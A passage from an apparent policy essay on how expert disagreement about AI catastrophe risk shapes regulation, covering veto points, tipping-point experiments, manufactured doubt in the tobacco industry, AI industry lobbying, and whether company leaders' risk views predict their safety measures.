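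Some regulators must also apply a cost-benefit test and can require a measure only if its estimated benefits justify its costs. The test can favor safety more than a company's own calculation would, because the agency counts everyone's losses and the company counts only its own. If the catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, the $1 billion safeguard passes whenever p is above 0.2%, as it is in four of the five estimates. But the agency has to settle on one figure. The expected benefit is $34 billion with the average estimate of 6.8%, but $0.5 billion with the lowest, which is too little for the safeguard to pass.

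With no past AI catastrophes to narrow the range of estimates, the average depends heavily on the most worried expert. Without that expert's 20% estimate, the average would be 3.5%. An opponent who discredited that expert would halve the rule's estimated benefits, though in this example the rule would still pass easily. A dispute over p is more likely to block a costly measure, such as a long pause in development, than a cheap one, such as a duty to report incidents.

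In a legislature, several people or groups may each be able to stop a bill. In the US Congress, a bill usually must pass committees and both chambers, and then the president can veto it. If five such actors each have an 80% chance of letting a bill through, and they decide independently, it passes 33% of the time. The unilateralist's curse follows the same arithmetic, and Bostrom and colleagues treat the two problems as equivalent. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed one that condemned Israeli settlements, on the grounds that it would impede peace talks. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest judgement about what is good for everyone.

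The more people who must agree to a measure, the less it can cost and still be adopted. Under the five estimates given earlier, if any one of the five people could impose a measure that would halve a $100 billion harm, the most worried would do so at any cost below $10 billion. If a majority had to agree, the cost would have to be below $1.5 billion. If all five had to consent, the cost could not exceed $50 million, because the most skeptical person would have to agree.

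The two problems can occur together in AI policy. A single optimistic company can release a dangerous model, and a single skeptical committee chair or president can block a law against releasing it. The least worried actor then decides the outcome, even if most of the others share the same fear. Disagreement probably has the most power to keep a measure from being adopted when both problems are present.

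Unlike the actors in the model, legislators can bargain. A sponsor can win over a skeptic by dropping a clause or delaying the start date, so disagreement may weaken a law rather than prevent it. Members of the same party also tend to block or pass a bill together, which makes a bill more likely to clear five hurdles than if each were independent. And when one legislature fails to act, another sometimes can, as California has done on frontier AI while Congress has not.

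### Not knowing where the danger begins

Even people who agree that a catastrophe is possible may not know what would trigger it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in laboratory games about climate change, in which players contributed their own money to prevent a shared disaster. In an experiment published in 2012, most groups prevented the disaster when they knew how much they had to contribute, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was needed.

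A follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about a tipping point is enough to make cooperation fail. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the set-up. Groups of ten bought chips, some at €0.10 and some at €1. Every chip paid each player €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each player lost €15. When players knew the group needed 150 chips, 80% of groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that the number was between 145 and 155, 40% did. When the range they were given was 140 to 160 or wider, none did.

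The players' incentives explain the sudden drop. If the group is about to reach a known threshold exactly, a player who keeps back one €1 chip causes a €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, keeping back a chip raises the chance of the loss by about one in twenty. That costs the player €0.75 on average, plus the €0.05 the chip would have paid, which is less than the €1 saved, so it is cheaper to let the others pay. With a range of 145 to 155, the chance rises by about one in ten, which costs €1.50, so the chip is worth contributing. Uncertainty about the damage doesn't create the same incentive to keep back a chip. Someone who knows the threshold and expects to lose anywhere from €10 to €20 by missing it is still better off spending the €1.

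Better information can restore cooperation if it is precise enough. In their own experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues had groups of six play for ten rounds. The amount needed to avoid catastrophe could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $108 and $132, and they succeeded more than twice as often as groups given no new information. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 made no difference.

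Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a larger experiment, with 750 people. Its results suggest that the effect of uncertainty depends on how much the group has to give up. When reaching the threshold took about three-quarters of the players' money, 64% of groups that knew the amount reached it, compared with 28% of groups that didn't. When it took about half, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions, and 80% of the groups that didn't know the amount still gave enough to reach the average threshold.

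The counterpart in AI would be the level of capability at which a model could escape control or help someone cause mass deaths. If the games are a guide, disagreement about whether such an event would kill a million people or a billion matters less than not knowing which model would make it possible. Developers who knew the level would have a strong reason to stop short of it together.

The danger from AI may have no sharp threshold, because it could grow gradually and depend on who uses a model and for what. The players in the games also built up their protection jointly, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one, but an AI company that holds back can't make up for another that goes too far.

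These games also tested uncertainty rather than disagreement, because every player had the same range of possible thresholds and knew that the others had it too. AI developers may each be fairly confident of a different threshold, and one that is sure the danger is several generations of models away would see no reason to contribute yet. The experiments had no players like that, so cooperation may fare worse when people disagree than it did in these games.

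## Does publicised dissent weaken support for regulation, and who publicises it?

The players in the tipping-point games all had the same information, and nobody was trying to mislead them. Voters learn about a danger from scientists, companies and campaigners who contradict one another, and some of these sources have a financial interest in what voters conclude. If hearing that experts disagree makes people less supportive of a rule, an opponent could weaken the rule just by publicising the dissent.

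### What people do when they hear that experts disagree

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied what 1,000 Americans heard about scientific agreement on an environmental problem, then measured their support for action. Even a small dissenting minority reduced support. *The gateway (mis)belief model*, a later study of climate misinformation, cites the experiment as showing lower support when people hear that 80% of scientists agree rather than 98%. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that the public assumes near-unanimity by default, so a stronger consensus won't help unless skeptics are almost silent.

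Climate campaigners have tried the reverse, telling people how much scientists agree. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, argued from an experiment with 1,104 Americans that this message first raises people's estimate of scientific agreement, which increases their belief in and worry about climate change, which in turn increases their support for action. Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalyzed the same data and found that people who had seen the message gave higher estimates of scientific agreement, but their beliefs and support for action did not differ significantly from those of the control group.

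*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with results closer to Kahan's reading. The experiment randomly assigned 10,527 people to three groups of about 3,500. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and another read an unrelated message. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

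| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that human activity is the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

Suppose the answers follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group. The person who read the 97% message would give the higher estimate of scientific agreement about 63% of the time, but would support action more strongly only 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

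The third group also read that 88% of climate experts call climate change a crisis. The group's estimates of agreement on that point rose by 0.23, but its members were no more willing to support action than people who had seen only the 97% figure. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade people. They also caution that participants were recruited through social media and were unusually educated, and that one short message is a weak treatment. Repeating it over years might have more effect.

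These results don't quite fit Aklin and Urpelainen's explanation. Before reading anything, the participants in the 27 countries put scientific agreement at 85% on average, and 72% of them underestimated it, so they were not assuming near-unanimity. Perhaps people who hear nothing about scientists support a policy for other reasons, and any mention of a dispute gives them a new reason to hesitate. That would also explain why hearing about dissent seems to lower support more than hearing about consensus raises it.

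Surveys suggest a larger effect of perceived agreement than these experiments do. *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* (Ding, Maibach and colleagues, 2011) found that Americans who think climate scientists disagree are less likely to support climate policy. But people who dislike a policy may convince themselves that experts are divided. In a study of vaccines, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, people who believed that scientists agreed were more supportive of vaccination, but telling people that 97% of medical scientists consider COVID-19 vaccines safe did not measurably raise support.

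No published experiment seems to have varied what people hear about agreement among AI experts and then measured their support for regulation. The nearest randomized study is Field's, in which short passages about the dangers of technology barely changed AI researchers' views. The public may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and views changed least among people who already knew the subject. The study had no control group, and people who go to a talk on AI risk are not typical voters.

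Researchers running an experiment on AI would have to choose which kind of agreement to report. They could truthfully say that 98% of surveyed experts want outside audits, or that 43% of another group think catastrophic risks are overstated. The second figure is more than twice the 20% minority in the environmental example. If Aklin and Urpelainen's result also holds for AI, disagreement about severity may already have caused most of the loss in public support for regulation that it will ever cause. Reporting agreement about measures might then be more useful than arguing about the odds of disaster, but nobody has tested this.

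Dissent could still hinder regulation even if it has only a small effect on the public. A legislator or regulator who needs an excuse to wait can cite it, and if supporters of regulation bear the burden of proof, the unresolved disagreement may be enough to prevent adoption.

### How the tobacco industry manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt means publicising or funding dissent to delay regulation, regardless of the evidence. The best-documented case is tobacco, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). By 1953, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin. That December, executives of the leading American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

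In January 1954, more than 400 newspapers carried the tobacco companies' advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised money for research. The companies set up a research committee under the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, who favored heredity as an explanation of cancer. Much of the research the industry funded was real science, but a good deal of it concerned causes of disease other than smoking. Between 1979 and 1985, one company, R.J. Reynolds, put $45 million into a medical research program directed by Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Industry representatives also pressed journalists to give both sides of the "controversy" equal space.

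The companies only had to keep the argument unresolved, not win it. Another company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product".

The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Warning labels followed in 1966, twelve years after the newspaper advertisement, and a ban on television and radio commercials for cigarettes took effect in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration got authority over tobacco only in 2009. Nobody can say how much of this delay the campaign caused. Tobacco-growing states had powerful legislators, governments liked the tax revenue, and tens of millions of voters smoked. Strong rules took decades even after the government officially accepted the science, so doubt was probably not the only obstacle.

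Historians can be confident about the tobacco companies' intent because lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents, which can be compared with what the companies said publicly at the time. In 1953, the Reynolds chemist Claude Teague reviewed the research and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, three scientists from the British industry toured American laboratories and reported that nearly everyone they met thought smoking caused cancer. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

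Without those documents, a reader in 1954 could have taken the advertisement for honest caution. Some of the dissent probably was honest. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. The industry paid Fisher as a consultant, but he smoked and liked unpopular statistical arguments, and may well have believed this one. An industry can spread doubt through sincere people by choosing which of them to fund and promote.

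Other campaigns have been cruder. The 1995 Leipzig Declaration disputed the consensus on climate change. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and twelve denied having signed it.

### Could doubt about AI serve the same purpose?

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum argues that publicised skepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) could weaken support for regulation. He distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding, from politicized skepticism, which has some other aim, such as preventing regulation. A person may express skepticism for both reasons.

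Baum gives three reasons to expect the tobacco pattern. Large corporations may build superintelligence and would have a strong financial reason to avoid restrictions. They could draw on plenty of existing honest skepticism. And because the technology has no precedent, the uncertainty could last a long time, even among scholars with no stake in it. AI researchers might also want to protect their field's funding. After early promises about AI were not met, a critical report in 1973 led to deep cuts in British funding, and some researchers may play down grand predictions for fear of another collapse.

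In 2018 Baum saw only hints of politicized skepticism about AI risk. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and only two of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence dismissed concerns about its risks. Baum warned that this might not last, since a company's publicity can contradict its own scientists, as when ExxonMobil publicly cast doubt on climate change while its researchers confirmed it. Baum expected politicized skepticism mainly where regulation threatens profits, and it was then unclear how profitable advanced AI would be.

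The financial motive is now much stronger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, and that AI companies, executives and investors have given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. These groups are super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors.

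That total includes money from donors with opposing aims. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

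The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

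After that, the networks largely avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and campaign finance observers thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and most Republicans backed by either network lost. These votes don't measure support for testing frontier models, since people mostly oppose data centers because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life. But they suggest that the public can turn against the industry even while experts disagree about catastrophic risk.

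Lobbying has grown as well. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight, and the New York primary contradicts one safety advocate's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

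None of these figures is evidence of manufactured doubt. Disclosure forms list the issues a company lobbied on but not which side it took, and a super PAC can frighten legislators without disputing any scientific claim. Its influence may be considerable even when its candidates lose, because a lawmaker who saw $8.1 million spent against a colleague may decide not to sponsor a bill. But this influence comes from money and would remain even if every expert agreed about the danger.

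The tobacco comparison fits AI in one important respect, because regulation threatens large profits in both industries and "wait for better evidence" is an appealing argument against it. It fits badly in other respects. By the 1960s the evidence on smoking was strong, and tobacco companies had to work to make it look weak. AI experts disagree about how severe the risks are, so opponents of regulation only have to quote them. Some AI companies have also campaigned to warn people that AI might kill everyone, and no tobacco company did this for cigarettes.

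### The charge in the other direction

Some critics think these warnings are the real manipulation. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

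Regulatory capture here means rules that favor the firms asking for them. The argument can hold even if everyone is honest. Suppose a law makes every developer pay for a $10 million audit. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a startup with $50 million would spend 20%. The large company could gain from the law even if the audits found nothing, because some smaller competitors would drop out of the market. A frightening warning may also work as advertising, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful.

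Sacks made a more specific case in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for pacing. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply that the two companies are the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He objected to the two things they wanted in return, relief from antitrust law and a government approval process. He said the first would let them "form a cartel" and the second would supersede product liability, the rule that makes a company pay for harm its product causes. A firm whose model had official approval might be harder to sue, so on this view the companies would get less competition and less liability in the name of safety.

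Sacks also told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He suggested that a researcher's much-publicized resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). But people who want strict rules also worry about regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Noah calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

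Anthropic's political spending gives the charge some support. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, says that the company nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that it outspent Nvidia in the second quarter. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology would presumably lobby too. The claim about startups is weaker, at least for California's SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks, as a venture capitalist, has interests of his own, so anyone who dismisses Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should be equally suspicious of his criticism.

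### Telling sincere claims from strategic ones

Both concern about AI and skepticism about it existed before there was money to be made from either view. Baum traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever smarter machines, to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, and finds skepticism about AI in work by Hubert Dreyfus from the same year. People who held a view before they could profit from it were probably sincere, but that doesn't show that a company that later pays to spread the view is sincere too.

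The best evidence would be internal company documents like those that exposed the tobacco companies. On the skeptical side, this might be a company's assessment predicting severe harm, written while its lobbyists were telling Congress that the danger was speculative. On the other side, it might be a memo in which executives who publicly warn of catastrophe treat it as remote, or calculate how many competitors a licensing rule would remove. So far, the public case against both sides rests mostly on their incentives. Lawsuits, leaks and whistleblowers could bring such documents to light, though perhaps only after many years, as with tobacco.

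Sacks's challenge is that companies that believe their own warnings should slow down without asking for anything. This looks like a quicker test of their sincerity. A company that slowed down despite serious harm to its business would give good evidence that it was sincere. A refusal would be much weaker evidence of insincerity, since even a frightened company may keep racing if it expects its rivals to.

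The details of what a company asks for may reveal more about its motives. A company that wants protection from competitors should prefer rules with high fixed costs and no exemption for small firms, along with a broad antitrust waiver. If it wants safety, it should accept a waiver limited to sharing test results and agreeing on pauses, with officials present, and should keep supporting a bill after an amendment makes the company liable for its own models.

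Skeptics can be tested in a similar way. Someone who sincerely thinks the danger is slight has little reason to fear cheap measures that gather evidence, such as incident reporting, because they should expect the reports to prove them right. They may still object to the paperwork, or to giving the government an opening for further regulation, so one refusal is weak evidence of insincerity. A company that opposed every measure that could produce evidence, while insisting that the lack of evidence was a reason to wait, would be more suspicious. Skeptics should also be able to say what finding would change their minds, and stick to that if the finding is made. The tobacco companies said for decades that nobody had proved smoking dangerous, and later argued in court that smokers had known the risks all along.

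A self-interested company can still support a useful rule. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Its smaller rivals opposed the law, partly because limits on advertising would make it harder to win customers from the market leader. They may have been right about Philip Morris's motives, but the law also let the agency regulate the contents and marketing of cigarettes, as health campaigners had wanted for years.

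## Do AI companies that rate the danger higher adopt more safeguards?

A company's motives for warning about AI are hard to establish, but its leaders' warnings and its conduct are easier to compare. The main developers sell similar products, but their leaders describe the danger very differently. If doubt about how serious the danger is keeps companies from adopting safety measures, the companies with the most worried leaders should have adopted the most measures.

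The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* has evidence on both how AI companies rate the danger and what safeguards they adopt. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected material on nine developers up to 3 June 2026.

### What the leaders say, and how the companies score

Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at roughly 25%. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10% to 20% in 2024, and told a jury in 2026 that it could kill everyone. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says the world must take the risks as seriously as climate change. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but by 2025 he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive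 but manageable". Peng Zhang, who heads the Chinese company Z.ai, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. None of the other eight chief executives signed it.

Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". In 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described AI deception as a longer-term, theoretical risk. Alexandr Wang, who took over Meta's AI work in 2025, had earlier co-written a paper warning that superintelligence could help people engineer biological weapons. The leaders of the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek rarely mention extreme risks. This may not mean they are skeptics, since Beijing reportedly told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval.

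To grade the companies, the institute gave evidence on 37 indicators to seven outside experts in AI and its governance. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The experts graded the domains they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much each indicator should count. They graded against fixed standards, so in principle every company could get an A. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains.

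| Company | Leaders on severe risk | Score | Safety framework | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Grave warnings | 2.66 | Published | Yes |
| OpenAI | Grave warnings, milder since 2025 | 2.28 | Published | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Serious warnings | 2.01 | Published | Yes |
| Meta | Dismissive, more concerned since 2025 | 1.32 | Published | Yes |
| Z.ai | Chief executive backs a ban on superintelligence | 0.88 | None | No |
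| Alibaba Cloud | Mostly silent | 0.87 | None | None reported |
| xAI | Grave warnings | 0.65 | Published | None reported |
| DeepSeek | Mostly silent | 0.47 | None | None reported |
| Mistral | Dismissive | 0.33 | None | None reported |

The five companies whose chief executives have warned of extreme danger score 1.70 on average, and the other four score 0.75. Of the 126 ways to split the nine companies into a group of five and a group of four, only seven give the group of five a lead this large or larger. If the scores were unrelated to the warnings, such a lead would appear about once in 18 tries.

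However, the whole gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI and Z.ai, whose chief executives have also given such warnings, average 0.77, about the same as the four companies whose chief executives haven't. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), found the same divide between the top three and the rest. A chief executive's concern about the danger therefore can't fully explain why those three score higher.

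Part of the correlation is also built into the scoring. In the information-sharing domain, companies earn credit for having leaders who acknowledge catastrophic risk and for endorsing the superintelligence statement, which the institute itself promoted. This matters little, because averaging the letter grades in only the four domains other than information sharing and existential safety moves Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai but otherwise leaves the ranking unchanged.

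A bias toward companies that publish a lot is harder to remove. The institute relies mostly on public documents and a survey of the companies, can't verify the companies' claims, and admits it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The five companies that answered the survey all scored higher than the four that didn't.

### Measures that pay for themselves

Some safety measures also make money. A filter that stops a chatbot from producing abuse protects the brand and reassures business customers. The decision rule described earlier can include this. If b is the commercial benefit of a measure, a company adopts it when

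b + p × e × L > c

where p is the chance of harm, e the share of it that the measure prevents, L the company's own loss and c the cost. Suppose a filter costs $20 million and brings in $50 million of business. A company that sees no danger at all will still want it. An outside test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might also cost $20 million but bring in only $5 million of goodwill. If the test would prevent a tenth of a $10 billion loss, it is worth paying for only if the company puts the chance of that loss above 1.5%.

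Companies that disagree about how severe the danger is should therefore all adopt the filter but differ in whether they adopt the test. If they differ just as much in whether they adopt filters, the reason is probably something other than belief, such as money or competence.

Wang and colleagues used 30 indicators to check whether companies kept their 2023 White House pledges, and the results allow a rough test. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers say market forces clearly encourage. All but Apple reported which uses were inappropriate. The eight companies whose models produced images or audio scored an average of 83.9% for labeling that output or tracing its origin.

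Far fewer companies met the indicators most closely tied to severe harm. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had done red-teaming on every risk named in the pledges, including biological weapons, nuclear weapons and AI systems that act autonomously. They were also the only two to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that let its AI safety institute test their models. No company met all three indicators for protecting model weights.

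The published totals make it possible to separate these five indicators from the other 25 for the six highest-scoring companies.

| Company | Full red-teaming, sharing with government and weight protection (out of 5) | Everything else (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 21 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 20 |
| Google | 1 | 22 |
| Amazon | 1 | 19 |
| Meta | 0 | 20 |

Anthropic and Meta, whose leaders then held very different views of the danger, did equally well on the 25 indicators. The entire difference in their scores comes from the other five. One would expect this if belief affects adoption mainly where a measure isn't profitable.

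The split is crude. Some of the 25 indicators, such as external red-teaming, also concern severe harm. Protecting weights has a commercial use, since they are among a developer's most valuable property, and Meta had less reason to guard them because it was giving away the weights of its main models. Without the weight indicators, OpenAI and Anthropic each score 2 out of 2 and the other four companies score 0. Companies that rate the danger higher still have more safeguards on this count, except for Google. Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, as Altman and Amodei had, but Google scored no higher than Amazon or Meta.

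Commercial value doesn't guarantee adoption either. A company that rewards outsiders for finding flaws gets cheap testing and has a strong incentive to advertise the rewards. Yet the average score for this pledge was only 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues link the low scores to company policies that leave outside researchers afraid of being sued.

### What the law requires

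The Chinese companies show a similar contrast between kinds of safety measure, though probably for a different reason. In the institute's index, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C− for current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, watermarking and privacy, while Meta got a D− and xAI an F. But Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

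Chinese law also treats current harms differently from the dangers specific to frontier models. Binding national rules require providers to assess the security of their services before launch and to label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 5% of turnover and removal from app stores. No binding national rule covers the frontier dangers. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both do more where the state requires it, although one company's chief executive wants a ban on superintelligence and the other's leaders hardly discuss the subject. The law doesn't fully explain what companies do, since DeepSeek works under the same rules and got only a D− for current harms.

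The law also seems to have influenced Mistral, which signed the full Code of Practice under the EU AI Act despite Mensch's views. Meta declined to sign. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does fit his stated fears.

OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Such a policy takes little effort to write, and Altman had signed the extinction statement, so neither the effort nor disbelief in the danger is an obvious explanation for not having one. California's SB 53 nevertheless requires OpenAI and other frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, whatever their leaders think of the danger.

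### Measures that even the worried companies lack

Companies with very worried leaders still seem to lack some cheap measures against severe harm, which suggests that belief in the danger is not enough. One such measure is independent review of a company's own safety tests, in which an outsider checks whether the tests were sound and whether the company interpreted the results correctly. The institute found no mention of such a review for the flagship model of any of the nine companies. Anthropic promises third-party audits in its safety framework, but this is only the first degree of adoption.

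Price probably isn't the obstacle. On the figures used above, a company that put the chance of a $10 billion loss at even 5% should be willing to pay $50 million for a review that cut that risk by a tenth. Amodei's 25% refers to AI as a whole, but the figure for one Anthropic model could be much lower and still reach 5%. The company may doubt that a review would catch much, or it may dislike the delay and the exposure of its secrets.

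Companies have since jointly promised audits, and according to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force set the end-of-year deadline for hiring the auditors. The deadline applies whether or not a company's leaders are worried. That fits the idea that companies will accept safeguards under a common rule even if they would not adopt them alone, although opinions about the danger were also changing during 2026.

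The reviewers also found no human uplift trials for any of the nine flagship models. These controlled experiments measure whether people who use a model get better at a dangerous task than people who don't. But Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models in a randomized laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, helped to fund. These companies evidently see value in the trials, but models are now released so quickly that trials with human subjects may take too long to repeat for each one.

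Pausing development costs much more than either of these measures. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to weaken before governments had set up a lasting alternative.

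Anthropic's case is the most informative. In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, replacing unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry. Yet the public warnings of its CEO, Dario Amodei, had become sharper over the same period. Competition explains the change better than doubt about the danger does, since several companies now make their safeguards depend on what their rivals do.

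### Warnings without safeguards, and the reverse

Musk has been warning about AI for longer than most of the other leaders, yet xAI ranks seventh of nine. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. The company has published a framework with thresholds, but the framework doesn't tie release decisions to them. xAI also neglects measures that would seem to be in its commercial interest. It received an F for current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people, including minors.

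Musk may not believe the warnings, or may think that xAI's models are less dangerous than those of its rivals. A more mundane explanation is that a chief executive's fear doesn't lead to safeguards unless someone has the staff and authority to act on it. Google has a similar problem. Hassabis warns about AI, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. The institute couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' consent. At OpenAI, company leaders can overrule the internal safety group.

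Z.ai's chief executive supports a ban on superintelligence, but the company has published no safety framework and told the institute it had commissioned no outside testing. Seven of the nine companies, including Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the central pledge was to publish a safety framework. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Z.ai and Mistral had not kept the pledge, though their leaders are at opposite extremes in what they say about superintelligence.

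Publishing a framework is also a fairly weak test. In the index, Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing theirs. Anthropic's rating comes from its own survey answer. SB 53 and the EU's rules have also given companies a legal reason to publish frameworks, so a framework updated in 2026 is weaker evidence of what a company believes than one from 2023.

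Meta is the main exception on the skeptical side. It named eight outside organizations that had worked on the safety of its Muse Spark model, including specialists in biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive AI. Anthropic named only the UK's AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.7. A longer list doesn't mean deeper testing, and Anthropic gave the UK institute access to the model's full written reasoning. Still, Meta's use of outside safety specialists is surprising given its leaders' past statements. Wang has said that Meta has a commercial reason to be careful, because people won't trust it with a personal AI that knows them intimately unless the company behaves responsibly.

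### Rich companies, worried staff and cheap talk

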